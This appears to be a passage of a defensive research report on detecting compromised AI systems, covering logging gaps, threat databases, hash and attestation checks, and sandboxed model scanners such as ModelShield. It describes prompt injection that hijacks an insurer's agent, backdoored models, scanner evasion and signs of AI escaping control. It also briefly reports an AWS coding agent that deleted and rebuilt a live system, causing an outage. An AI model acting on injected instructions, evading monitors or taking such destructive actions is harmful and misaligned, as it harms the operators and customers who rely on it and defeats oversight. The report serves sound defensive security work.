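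These assumptions remove the defender's chance to notice an attack. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can query the model without limit and that the defender can't respond by blocking an account or raising an alarm. IBM's open-source toolbox for testing AI security lists 31 defences against doctored inputs. All of them modify the model, either to filter such inputs or to improve its performance on them, and none monitors how people use it.

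Reviewers have a good reason to be strict, however, because many published defences have failed as soon as someone designed an attack specifically for them. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge earlier research showing that most defences against doctored inputs worked by obscuring the mathematical signal that attackers follow, and that attackers could easily get around this. A lower standard might have led to more papers on detection without producing detectors that worked. Eykholt and colleagues give no figures for how often conferences reject each kind of paper, so their account of reviewers is plausible but untested.

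Bug bounties favour research on vulnerabilities because they reward people for reporting them. An outsider can usually demonstrate a flaw from their own computer but can't see the records that would reveal an intruder.

Experts' plans for the field show a similar preference. In *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to test it, second for cost-effectiveness. None of the ten areas they ranked most important is specifically about detecting a compromise, although the tenth, a framework for managing the risks of agents, includes continuous monitoring. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop used to produce the rankings. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers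 checked it for bias.

### Records that researchers and security teams can't see

The best-known evidence about operators predates the spread of chatbots and agents. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems.

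Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28, which doesn't match its results.) Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

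Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft described machine-learning environments as "illegible" to security analysts, who could not see how the models were operating. An ordinary computer's operating system records important events, such as the start of a new program, and sends them to software that collects alerts from across the organisation. Analysts can then search for unusual events or reconstruct what an intruder did. Kumar and colleagues proposed similar logging for models. Developers would decide which activities matter, run the attacks they fear most and check that each leaves a recognisable trace. They left open what an investigator should collect after an attack, but listed the model file, past queries, training data and hardware among the possibilities.

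The organisations' fears poorly predicted the compromises that later came to light. When Kumar and colleagues asked the organisations which attack would affect them most, ten chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. None chose attacks through the machine-learning supply chain or software dependencies, which is how attackers reached LiteLLM's users in 2026. Each organisation could name only one attack, so they may have considered these routes dangerous too. Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure against manipulation, and some organisations expected their cloud providers to provide that protection. Organisations that make these assumptions have little reason to keep their own records.

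Eighteen of the organisations interviewed had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in fields where security is especially important, and most were in the United States or Europe. None were start-ups. If even these organisations lacked tools, less security-conscious ones were probably no better off in 2020, but the figures are weak evidence about 2026.

They also only partly support the idea that separate records are to blame, because at some of the organisations the developer and the security specialist worked in the same team or were the same person. *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response* (Avendano, 2022) reports that by 2022 the security company HiddenLayer was offering to send alerts about models to the software security teams already used. That makes shared records technically possible, but it doesn't show how many organisations have them.

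Newer interviews don't show whether security analysts can now read a model's records. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports a study inspired by Kumar and colleagues' work, but the study's first set of interviews with industry professionals focused on kinds of vulnerability. The paper also describes a study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, who concluded that machine-learning practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because they gave priority to making the system work. This suggests that the lack of interest extended beyond Kumar and colleagues' sample.

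Outside researchers have even less access. *AI Security Priorities* ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, but operators have reasons to be reluctant to share. A full report on a compromised agent could include its memory, its messages and the data it could reach. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that such reports could leak private information and that attackers might target the reporting system. Companies may also want to protect their intellectual property, and European privacy law limits what they can disclose about individuals.

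Some security vendors have access to data that independent researchers lack. HiddenLayer's software sends the numerical form of each input, together with the model's answer, to the company's servers, which could give the company data from many live systems. But Avendano describes the detection methods as proprietary, and the company keeps them on its own servers partly so that attackers can't study them. This secrecy protects customers, but it also prevents other researchers from checking how well the methods work or building on them.

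Operators may have no relevant records to share, because they never logged the event or have already deleted the logs. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months of logs for high-risk systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it doesn't specify fields for tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. Six months may also pass before an operator recognises an attack that built up gradually.

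### What the public databases contain

Public databases mostly describe weaknesses and harms, which limits how far they can make up for the shortage of operators' records. Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed these databases to see whether they could support threat intelligence for AI, meaning information about attackers and the traces they leave.

| Source | What it contains | Main limit for detecting a compromise |
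|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | Concentrates on development and doesn't cover operation |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, as of March 2026 | Collects all kinds of harm, most details of attacks being optional |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' methods, with case studies | Includes tests by researchers as well as real attacks |
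| Lists of malicious models | File hashes, repository names and network addresses | Covers few cases |

AVID's 40 vulnerabilities all date from 2022 and 2023, although contributors added two reports in 2025. One entry concerns a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and whose rating of "This film was filmed in [country]" was biased by the country named. This bias is worth recording, but it did not involve an attacker.

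AIID is much larger and similarly broad. Its entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that contributed to a sudden market crash, and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. Nearly every entry lists the system, the organisation said to have deployed it, and whoever suffered harm. Contributors can also record an attacker's intent, but do so inconsistently. The standard fields don't include when an intruder got in or how the operator found out, the facts someone designing a detector would most want.

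MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI, comes closer to what a security team needs. Krawczyk and colleagues rate it and AIID as the most mature and reliable of the sources. However, not every case study in ATLAS describes a crime. Eykholt and colleagues examined four, and in three of them security researchers had either found an exposed system or tested an attack themselves. In the fourth, fraudsters used animated photographs to fool a Chinese facial recognition system and issue fake tax invoices. Krawczyk and colleagues cite another study that found 89 "real-world" attack scenarios in ATLAS and AIID. If those scenarios resemble these four cases, fewer than 89 were actual attacks.

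Lists of malicious models contain the most direct evidence of compromise. The review reproduces the hashes of four files from two Hugging Face repositories, and an operator could compare these hashes with those of its own files. But only a few investigations have produced such lists.

Public records of vulnerabilities have improved more than those of compromises. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register flaws in machine-learning systems with CVE, the catalogue that assigns identification numbers to publicly known software vulnerabilities. By 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues could cite CVE entries for flaws in Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot, but they found no equivalent standard for reporting a security incident involving an agent.

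Confirmed attacks may also be scarce because attackers seldom need the methods that researchers study. Pustozerova and colleagues note that most attackers prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks, which are cheaper and more reliable. Eykholt and colleagues describe a study of a working phishing-page detector that found little sign of inputs designed to fool it. None of the inputs it did find used a published attack. Instead, attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. If attackers behave this way, a shortage of specialised detectors may be less serious than it appears, because ordinary security monitoring could detect many of them as they break in, though it might not reveal what they then did to the model.

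Weak detection may be one reason so few attacks have been confirmed. The shortage of confirmed attacks may also keep detection weak, because it is harder to design better detectors with only small databases of attacks.

### Detection before the Oxford programme

Oxford's statement that no specific methods exist was too strong when it was made. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten methods for detecting doctored inputs. Their failure is evidence that detection is difficult, but researchers had clearly been trying. Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight, an existing detector that looks for suspiciously similar queries, and it caught 59% to 93% of attacks when the attacker made no effort to avoid it.

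Companies were also selling detection by then. HiddenLayer announced its product in October 2022, almost two years before the Oxford programme. It monitors the inputs and outputs of a customer's model for signs of an attack. Avendano traces the idea to 2019, when HiddenLayer's future founders worked for an antivirus company and someone found a way to make almost any malware look harmless to the antivirus company's model. In one demonstration, HiddenLayer attacked a malware classifier and received "a flurry of alerts". Avendano doesn't report how many attacks the product missed or how often it flagged harmless queries, so the post doesn't show how well it worked.

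These methods detect attacks, and the Oxford researchers' claim may cover only compromised systems. But the programme's description also refers to a gap in the ability to "detect attacks on AI systems", and detectors for attacks did exist.

### When fixing the flaw comes first

Researchers may also have concentrated on vulnerabilities because it was often sensible to do so. A repair that makes an attack impossible protects every operator who installs it in time, whereas a detector can only alert an operator once the attacker has arrived. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a LiteLLM case, separate from the malicious packages of March. Attackers took no more than 36 hours to exploit a flaw in the software, and they went after databases containing keys for AI services. An alarm would have prompted the victims to replace their keys, but an early repair would have kept the keys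 safe.

Looking for vulnerabilities has a good record in ordinary software. After Microsoft introduced a systematic process for finding flaws during development, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, according to Kumar and colleagues. Other changes between the two versions may have contributed.

AI models are hard to repair. The standard remedy for doctored inputs is to train the model on examples of them. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, this raised the classifier's accuracy under the stronger attack from about 2% to only 52%, and it lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 93% to 83%. When a repair reduces normal accuracy and still leaves the model this vulnerable, operators have to expect some attacks to succeed, which makes detection more valuable. Detection also matters after a successful repair, because the repair doesn't undo an earlier compromise.

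A narrower version of the Oxford claim holds. Nobody appears to have published a general method for detecting whether a deployed AI system has been compromised, along with evidence that it works on live systems. Methods for detecting particular attacks do exist, and some are on sale. In their 2026 review, Krawczyk and colleagues still leave to future research the question of which signs show that someone has tampered with a model.

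## Signs of compromise and the records that show them

Security teams recognise many attacks on ordinary computers by looking for indicators from earlier attacks. The simplest indicator is a file hash. Investigators who find a malicious program at one company publish its hash, and other companies search their machines for matching files. They can do the same with the network addresses that malware contacts. Other indicators describe behaviour. For example, a word processor that opens a command line and connects to an unfamiliar server is suspicious regardless of what the attacker has named the files.

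Exact indicators, such as file hashes, are quick to check and seldom flag anything harmless, but a small change defeats them. Altering one byte of a file gives it an entirely different hash. The problem is worse when the attack is a sentence, because anybody can reword it. A stored hash of "Forward this mailbox to the address below" would not match the hash of "Send every message here to the following address". An attacker could write a thousand versions or translate one into another language, and each would need its own entry. The behaviour is harder to disguise, since the agent has to forward the mailbox for the attack to work.

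### Indicators for data, models and prompts

Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange propose unusual patterns in datasets, suspicious weights and modified training scripts as new indicators to go with the hashes and addresses in existing lists of malicious models. They suggest that researchers also look into odd outputs and suspicious model updates.

A modified training script is the easiest of these signs to act on, because an operator can compare it line by line with the approved copy. Unusual patterns in a dataset and suspicious weights are vaguer. The review gives no threshold for either, so a security team couldn't yet program a scanner to detect them.

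An operator could store known prompt injections and compare new inputs with them. Krawczyk and colleagues list public collections that might supply the examples, along with quality ratings from HiddenLayer. One recommended collection has 5,000 prompts, 40% of them attacks, and another has 3,750. HackAPrompt has 602,000, but HiddenLayer advises against it because its prompts are unlabeled and cover a narrow range of attacks. The collection of 5,000 mixes injections with role-play jailbreaks, so a match wouldn't necessarily mean that an agent had been hijacked.

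Network addresses can be weak evidence too. The review reproduces an investigation of nine malicious models that one user had uploaded to Hugging Face. The investigators looked up four related addresses in a threat database. Two belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea and had no earlier attacks listed. The last attack listed for a third was in 2019. An operator whose server contacted one of these addresses would have reason to investigate, but the contact alone wouldn't establish a compromise.

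### From a stored indicator to a match

For example, an operator checking for matches with glockr1/ballr7, one of the malicious repositories in the review, would have an entry listing the repository's name, an associated network address and the SHA-1 hashes of two files. SHA-1 is a standard formula that reduces a file of any size to 40 characters. One of the two hashes begins with 1733506c.

Suppose an engineer at the insurer downloads a model for sorting claims from a repository with a different name. Before anyone loads the file, a scanner computes its SHA-1 hash and checks it against the list. If all 40 characters match, the file is the known malicious one. The scanner blocks it, and the security team searches its records for other machines that downloaded the file or contacted the listed address. A matching hash shows that the file arrived, but a connection to the address would be better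 evidence that its code had run.

If the attacker had changed one byte, the exact search would have found nothing. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore describe ways to search for similar items. In one of these, deep hashing, software extracts features of a model or dataset, such as its weights, its architecture or the way it splits up text, and converts them into a short string of ones and zeros, so that similar items receive similar strings. The search compares two strings by their Hamming distance, the number of positions where they differ.

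Suppose the stored string is 10110010 and the altered file produces 10110110. They differ only in the sixth position, so their distance is 1. An unrelated model that produces 01001110 is at a distance of 6 from the stored string. A scanner that flags anything within a distance of 2 would catch the altered file and pass the unrelated model. Real strings are much longer, and raising the threshold can catch more altered files but also flag more harmless ones.

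The review also covers methods from malware analysis. TLSH and LZJD summarise a file in a digest and score how alike two digests are, while fuzzy hashing looks for partial matches between files. Semantic consistency hashing learns how to convert items into strings, so that a slightly changed item keeps almost the same string. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest running exact and similarity searches together and combining the scores. A similarity search could also help find reworded prompts if the software converts sentences by meaning, but it might then flag a security newsletter that quotes an attack.

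The evidence for these methods comes from malware and other data, and the review reports no test on compromised models. Backdoors are particularly difficult because an attacker can make one by slightly altering a clean model. A search loose enough to find new versions of the altered model could also flag the original and legitimate adaptations of it. When an approved copy exists, signatures and attestation avoid this problem by comparing the file with that copy.

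### Normal and abnormal use

Indicators help mainly with attacks that resemble something investigators have already seen. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed a model of intrusion detection based on the more general premise that misuse of a system shows up as abnormal use. A detector built on this premise requires a description of normal use, but not of the attack. If a clerk who opens 30 files a day downloads 3,000 at night, the detector can raise an alarm without any information about how someone obtained the clerk's password.

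A hijacked agent that stays within its normal permissions is hard to detect. Suppose a claim form contains a hidden instruction to look up another customer's policy and email it to the claimant. The insurer's agent opens a policy and emails a customer, as it does hundreds of times a day from the same account. The number of actions, their timing and the type of recipient all look normal.

Defenders of ordinary networks have a similar problem with attackers who use tools already installed on a victim's computers. CTID, a research centre at the non-profit MITRE, says many such techniques leave traces "indistinguishable from benign behavior". It recommends adding context and scoring each log source by how well it separates malicious from harmless use. CTID (2026) asks security teams to try this on one or two techniques and measure how it affects false positives, missed detections and analysts'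 workload.

For the insurer, the relevant context is the claim the agent was working on. Emailing a policy is normal, but emailing the policy of someone unconnected with that claim is not. Denning's premise can therefore still work if the operator records which request led to each action. It works less well when the attacker wants something the agent might have done anyway, such as approving the claim it was working on. The action and its context then both look normal, and the operator can detect the attack only by finding that the instruction came from a claimant's document instead of the insurer.

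In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used 14 expert interviews to look for signs that an AI system has escaped human control. The interviewees favoured signs in the output, such as an agent doing far more than its task required or using sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. Activity faster than any human could sustain had little value as a sign because it is easy to mimic. It would help the insurer even less, since its agent always works at machine speed. Bollinger and colleagues haven't validated these signs against real incidents, and the signs can appear without an attacker. For example, they describe a coding agent at AWS that deleted and rebuilt a live system during a routine repair in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage.

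Drift can make a system's inputs or behaviour abnormal without any attack, so an abnormality doesn't prove compromise. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, describes software that found fewer polyps (growths in the bowel) when the medical centre or the lighting changed. The paper proposes monitors that check whether new inputs still resemble the data a model learned from. These monitors can work without the correct answers, but they give only a yes-or-no verdict. An operator who learns that today's images are unusual doesn't know whether a hospital bought a new camera or someone tampered with the files.

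To tell compromise from drift, the operator can compare the alarm with other records. A change that affects every user on the day the cameras were replaced is probably drift. A change confined to one account is more suspicious, especially if the account's owner benefits from the errors. The operator can also rerun saved inputs several times on an approved copy of the model. If the copy does well where the deployed model does badly, the deployed system has changed. If both do badly, the inputs may have drifted, although the approved copy could also be compromised.

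These comparisons can mislead when an attacker poisons data slowly or spreads doctored inputs across many accounts, because the resulting change resembles drift. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals, which makes sense as the world changes. But recalibrating during an attack may make its effects part of the monitor's baseline.

### Records of an attack on an agent

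Looking for context and rerunning old inputs both require records that an operator may not have. Lejeail and Mooney, who work for the monitoring company Datadog, found that application logs may include an agent's final call to another program but not the prompt, retrieved content or tool result that led to it. Datadog sells a product to fill this gap, but the gap is also clear from the insurer's case.

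Suppose a customer complains that a stranger has received their policy. The email log shows that the agent sent it, and the record of tool calls shows that the agent opened the policy while handling someone else's claim. The retrieved text contains the hidden instruction, and the source record identifies the account that uploaded the form. The memory record shows whether the agent saved the instruction, which would put later conversations at risk too. With only the email log, the insurer's investigators could not tell a hijacking from a mistake by the agent.

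The table sets out what ordinary security tools would typically capture, though products and settings differ.

| Record | What it tells an investigator | Do ordinary tools capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | What the agent read and who supplied it | In part. Web and email logs usually show the sender and time, but seldom the text that reached the model |
| Model and prompt version | Which system to use when rerunning the request | Seldom. Release records show what the team deployed, but may not link a version to each answer |
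| Retrieved text | Whether a document contained the attacker's instruction | Seldom. A file log may show that a program opened a document, but not which passage the model received |
| Tool calls | What the agent did and in what order | In part. Application logs may show the last call without the earlier steps |
| Identity used | Whose permissions the agent had | Mostly. Login records show the account, but many users' requests may share it |
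| Memory writes | Whether the attack can affect later conversations | In part. A database log may show the change, but not the conversation that caused it |

The kinds of data defenders already use help explain these gaps. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogues attacks on ordinary computers and the data that can reveal them. *Updates* (2026), MITRE's notes for the October release, lists revised entries for data such as new processes, opened files, network traffic and logins. None of the revised entries is specific to prompts, retrieved text or an agent's memory. The revised entry for application logs could cover all three, but only if the application's developers log them.

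Operators may also have to turn on logging themselves. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* explains that Azure AI Services, Azure OpenAI and Copilot Studio each log differently, and that customers must configure each one before they can collect the records in one place. A company that runs agents on all three but configures only two will have no diagnostic logs from the third.

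### The case for existing tools

Some practitioners think AI requires less change than this suggests, since AI systems are software and security teams already know how to monitor software. In *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS*, Crone (2026) argues that AI has changed the threats but not the fundamentals of detection engineering. Her employer, the security company Expel, adds labels from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, to alerts that already carry labels from ATT&CK. Each alert gets one main technique label, which must describe what the detector observed, not what the analyst suspects the attacker intended. An analyst who has never seen an attack can then look up related techniques in about a minute.

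The known compromises partly support this view. The malware in LiteLLM stole passwords, and the intruders on Ray clusters ran cryptocurrency miners, both familiar problems for security teams. Buying a specialised AI detector before properly monitoring servers and accounts would be a poor use of money.

But ordinary tools miss attacks in which every program runs as intended and only the meaning of the text has changed. A model's answers also vary from run to run. For both reasons, Microsoft recommends adding AI-specific signals to existing logs and evaluating the system's behaviour as well as its operation. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) similarly calls traditional security models essential but incomplete.

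These positions are largely compatible. Crone describes how analysts write and label detections, and they can apply the same methods to a record of retrieved text as to a record of logins. But someone has to produce the record first, and an operator that rents its model from another company may be unable to, because the provider holds some of the evidence. Bollinger and colleagues note that outsiders cannot access many of the most diagnostic traces, including telemetry from inside the model and internal API logs.

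### Detection guidance in ATLAS

ATLAS gives defenders much less help with detection than ATT&CK does. In October 2025, MITRE replaced the detection notes in ATT&CK with two more structured kinds of entry (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A detection strategy is a general approach to finding a particular technique, and an analytic adapts it to a particular platform (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). By October 2026, the part of ATT&CK covering companies' computer systems had 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for 706 techniques and sub-techniques.

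ATLAS is smaller, with about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in the May 2026 release, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Its documentation, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms in April 2026, lists tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, but no entries for detection. Cunningham and Dotter's summary of the latest phase of work, which involved 16 companies, reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, but doesn't mention detection strategies or analytics. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so this could change quickly.

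The closest equivalent is an ATLAS mitigation, republished in Prompt Risk DB, that recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs. For agents, it also recommends logging intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and identity. These logs would cover much of what the insurer's investigators would need. Logging tool calls is also meant to help detect malicious ones, but a security team would still have to work out how a malicious call differs from a normal one.

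MITRE couldn't write a useful detection strategy for every technique in ATLAS, because some take place where the operator has no records. CyberDefenders gives the example of an attacker who trains a substitute model offline and uses it to develop an attack. The victim may see nothing until the attack arrives.

MITRE is also making it easier for operators to test their own detection. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts, planned for public release, that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot. An operator could run the attack, then check whether its logs contain the injected text and whether any alarm went off. The October release of ATT&CK also adds AI-related techniques, so some guidance on detecting attacks on AI may appear there instead of in ATLAS.

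### Shared formats, rules and reports

Security vendors have begun to write detection rules for AI, mostly for their own products. In 2025 an author at the monitoring company Splunk used a testing tool to attack a language model and a tool server in a laboratory, converted the logs to a common file format, and published four example rules matched to ATLAS techniques. Other teams can copy this procedure, but the rules came from staged attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well such rules would work against a real attacker or amid ordinary traffic.

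Matching rules to ATLAS gives companies a shared name for an attack, but it doesn't standardize their logs. Anyone writing a rule to detect suspicious tool calls has to know where the log records the tool's name, the user and the text the agent had read. This can be a problem even within one company, since Microsoft's three platforms have separate mechanisms.

Formats for exchanging threat reports are more mature because security teams already had them. In *CTI4AI*, Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal (2022) adapted STIX, a standard format for describing threats, by adding fields for the type of AI attack, how the model is hosted and what people use it for. They proposed sending the reports through existing channels such as TAXII, a protocol for exchanging threat information, or MISP, an open-source sharing platform.

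Nguyen and colleagues attacked an image classifier with slightly altered pictures, reducing its accuracy from 90.74% to 44.41%, and encoded the result in a report. The report describes the attack as possible, easy and within the means of an individual. It is not an indicator of compromise, because it contains no file hash, network address or pattern of actions that another operator could search for. It would help that operator test a similar model, but not discover whether someone had already attacked it.

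Some of the AI material that sharing platforms already carry also helps with preventing attacks rather than detecting a compromise. MISP data published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes mitigations from ATLAS, such as training a model to resist doctored inputs. The platform can evidently distribute information about AI attacks.

The US Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published a playbook for sharing AI threat information in January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) says the playbook is for companies that provide, develop or adopt AI. CyberScoop reports that the playbook includes instructions for reporting new vulnerabilities and a checklist for sharing information about an incident or vulnerability. CISA (2025) describes the processes as voluntary and says they can help protect organisations "if adopted".

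A voluntary playbook can make reporting easier for a company that has found a compromise and is willing to disclose it, but it does little about compromises the company hasn't noticed or evidence that a supplier holds. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues were still calling for formal data-sharing arrangements between infrastructure providers and independent monitors. They observed that the cloud companies and API vendors able to see the relevant traffic were not the organisations watching for AI safety risks. Their main concern was AI systems escaping human control, but some of the same traffic could help reveal an agent that an attacker had hijacked.

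## Checking models and serving software for tampering

Some parts of an AI system, such as the model's weights and the software that serves them, should not change between releases. An operator can check these parts by comparing them with approved copies, without knowing what an attack looks like or what counts as normal use.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Suppose the insurer has tested and approved a model. An engineer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the serving software. Whenever a server starts, it hashes its own copies and compares the results with the engineer's. This check would expose the accomplice's doctored copy at the next restart.

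The lists of malicious models use SHA-1 hashes, which are adequate for recognising a known file. But researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest supplier could submit one for approval and deliver the other. To check that a delivered file is the approved one, operators should use a stronger hash function such as SHA-256.

An intruder who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the list of hashes. The engineer therefore signs the list with a private key, a secret number that never goes on the servers. Each server holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. Before loading the model, the server verifies the list's signature and then checks the files against the list. If an intruder has changed the list, the signature will no longer match.

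If the intruder controls the whole server, they can change the checking program so that it always reports success. Attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software or model a machine is running, moves the decision to another computer. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. As the server starts, each program is hashed before it runs, and a security chip adds the hash to a running total. The new total is H(old total ‖ new hash), where H is the hash formula and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the total but can't set it back, so a malicious program can't erase the evidence that it started.
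2. The program that loads the model hashes the weights and adds that hash too. Without this step, attestation covers the software but not the model.
3. The insurer's checking computer sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number and the total with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the total with the one that the approved files should produce. The random number stops an intruder from resending an answer that the chip gave before the attack.

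A match shows that the server loaded the approved files, but not that those files were clean. If the model learned a backdoor in training, it already had the backdoor when the engineer computed the hash. Signatures have the same weakness when an attacker gets into the release process. The attacker's code got into Amazon Q through AWS's own release process, so a signature added at the end of that process would have been valid.

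A match also doesn't cover what the model reads. The insurer can add a fixed system prompt to the signed list, and a check like this could have blocked the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt if the employee couldn't sign the new version. Stored memory and retrieved documents are harder to check because they change all day for legitimate reasons, so they have no approved hash. The insurer could sign each memory as the assistant saves it, which would reveal later edits. But if a prompt injection made the assistant save a false memory, that memory would also get a valid signature.

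### Running a model file to see what it does

*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* recommends isolated test environments as well as cryptographic checks. Isolated testing is useful because a malicious file can have a valid hash. Some model formats, notably Python's pickle, can run code as soon as software loads them, while others, such as SafeTensors, prevent this by design.

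Most scanners are static, meaning they read a file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can evade these scanners by using an unlisted function that does the same thing, or by compressing the file in a way the scanner can't read. Harmless models also use some of the listed functions, which causes false alarms.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) run the model instead. Their tool, ModelShield, loads the model in an isolated process, gives it a made-up input and records its system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

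It is hard to tell which system calls come from the model, because a single command to load a model can produce thousands of them, many from the machine-learning framework or the graphics processor's software. ModelShield therefore wraps the framework's functions for loading and running models. When one of these functions starts, the wrapper records an identifier, the phase (loading or running) and the number of the thread (strand of work) the function is using. For every system call, a monitor inside the operating system looks up the thread number and attaches the matching identifier. If the model starts another thread or program, ModelShield copies the identifier to it, so an attacker can't hide where a call came from by handing the work to a second program.

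ModelShield then compares the calls with 195 patterns of attack, of which 83 describe the theft of sensitive information. The others include ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and remote control. Each pattern is a sequence of steps, such as opening a file of login keys, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data over that connection. For patterns like this, ModelShield also checks that the amount sent is plausible given the amount read, so a model that reads a network settings file and separately downloads its weights shouldn't trigger an alarm.

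Ali and Case tested ModelShield and six other tools, including PickleBall, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files from a dataset published with PickleBall.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Runs the model | 84 | 252 |
| PickleBall | Static | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 |
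| PickleScan | Static | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 |

ModelShield caught only 56% of the malicious files, compared with PickleScan's 94%, but it was the only tool with no false alarms. Because that result comes from only 252 harmless files, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, which would mean roughly 1,700 false alarms in a scan of 145,000 harmless models.

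The 37 misses are less worrying than they look. Of these, 23 ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message. Four were broken, and one had been mislabelled as malicious. Another five needed software packages that the test computer lacked, and ModelShield caught all five once the researchers installed the packages. The last four were written for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. An operator might still want to know about a file that only prints a message, since its author has shown that they can run code on the operator's machine, and a static scanner can report such a file.

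ModelShield caught all 29 published variants of attacks designed to evade scanners, which no static scanner did. However, the test favored ModelShield because the researchers gave 25 of the variants a payload that accessed a login key, so that each would do something visible.

They also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms in March, April and May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of these and ModelAudit 93%, but this comparison leaves out any malicious models that ModelShield missed. In a fairer check on a subset of 10,000 models, the static scanners together flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed only eight of these as malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of the eight.

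One of the 41 would have let an attacker control the victim's computer remotely. Its page described a model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. The file had been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times when ModelShield flagged it.

ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is slower than the static scanners but quick enough for an operator checking a download. It can miss code that waits for a particular date or input. It also can't detect a backdoor in the weights that only changes the model's answers, because giving a wrong answer doesn't require an unusual system call. Ali and Case recommend using static scanners as well.

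### Malicious code in the serving software

Serving software often loads extensions from other developers to make models run faster on particular chips. Some of these extensions can read and change the numbers inside a model as it runs. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension to test whether existing defences would detect it.

They point out that a signature confirms which extension the operator installed, but not what it does when it runs. The same is true of reproducible builds, in which other people compile the published source code and check that they get an identical file. Attestation makes it harder to secretly install an unapproved extension, but it doesn't restrict an approved one. ModelShield probably wouldn't help either, because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the framework, and this extension avoids conspicuous system calls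 such as opening a network connection.

None of the five malware scanners in the study identified the extension as malicious. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the public rules they surveyed don't cover this kind of attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanners would work with suitable rules.

The researchers also tested whether performance counters, which summarise a model's activity as it runs, could reveal the extension. For each layer, they recorded the processing time and four statistics about the output: the share of zeros, the mean, the standard deviation and the entropy (a measure of how varied the values are). They collected 150 records without the extension and 150 with it attacking, 50 for each of three types of attack. They trained a classifier on 270 records and tested it on the other 30, repeating this ten times with different divisions of the data.

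The classifier was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, was 0.492. Guessing would give 0.5.

With 300 records, the margin of error on the accuracy is about six percentage points, so the true accuracy could be slightly better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. But the people who designed the extension also chose the detector, and they tested only one set of coarse statistics and one type of classifier. More detailed measurements might work better.

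Rahaman and colleagues suggest that operators disable extension interfaces they don't use and rerun a sample of the model's calculations on independent software. Rerunning calculations could reveal altered results even if the operator has no description of the attack. But different chips round numbers differently, so the operator would have to ignore small discrepancies, and an attacker could try to keep the alterations small enough to be ignored.

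### Testing a model from outside

An operator that rents a model through an API can't hash the weights or inspect the server. It can still sample the model's answers and compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. The comparison has to be statistical because the answers vary from run to run.

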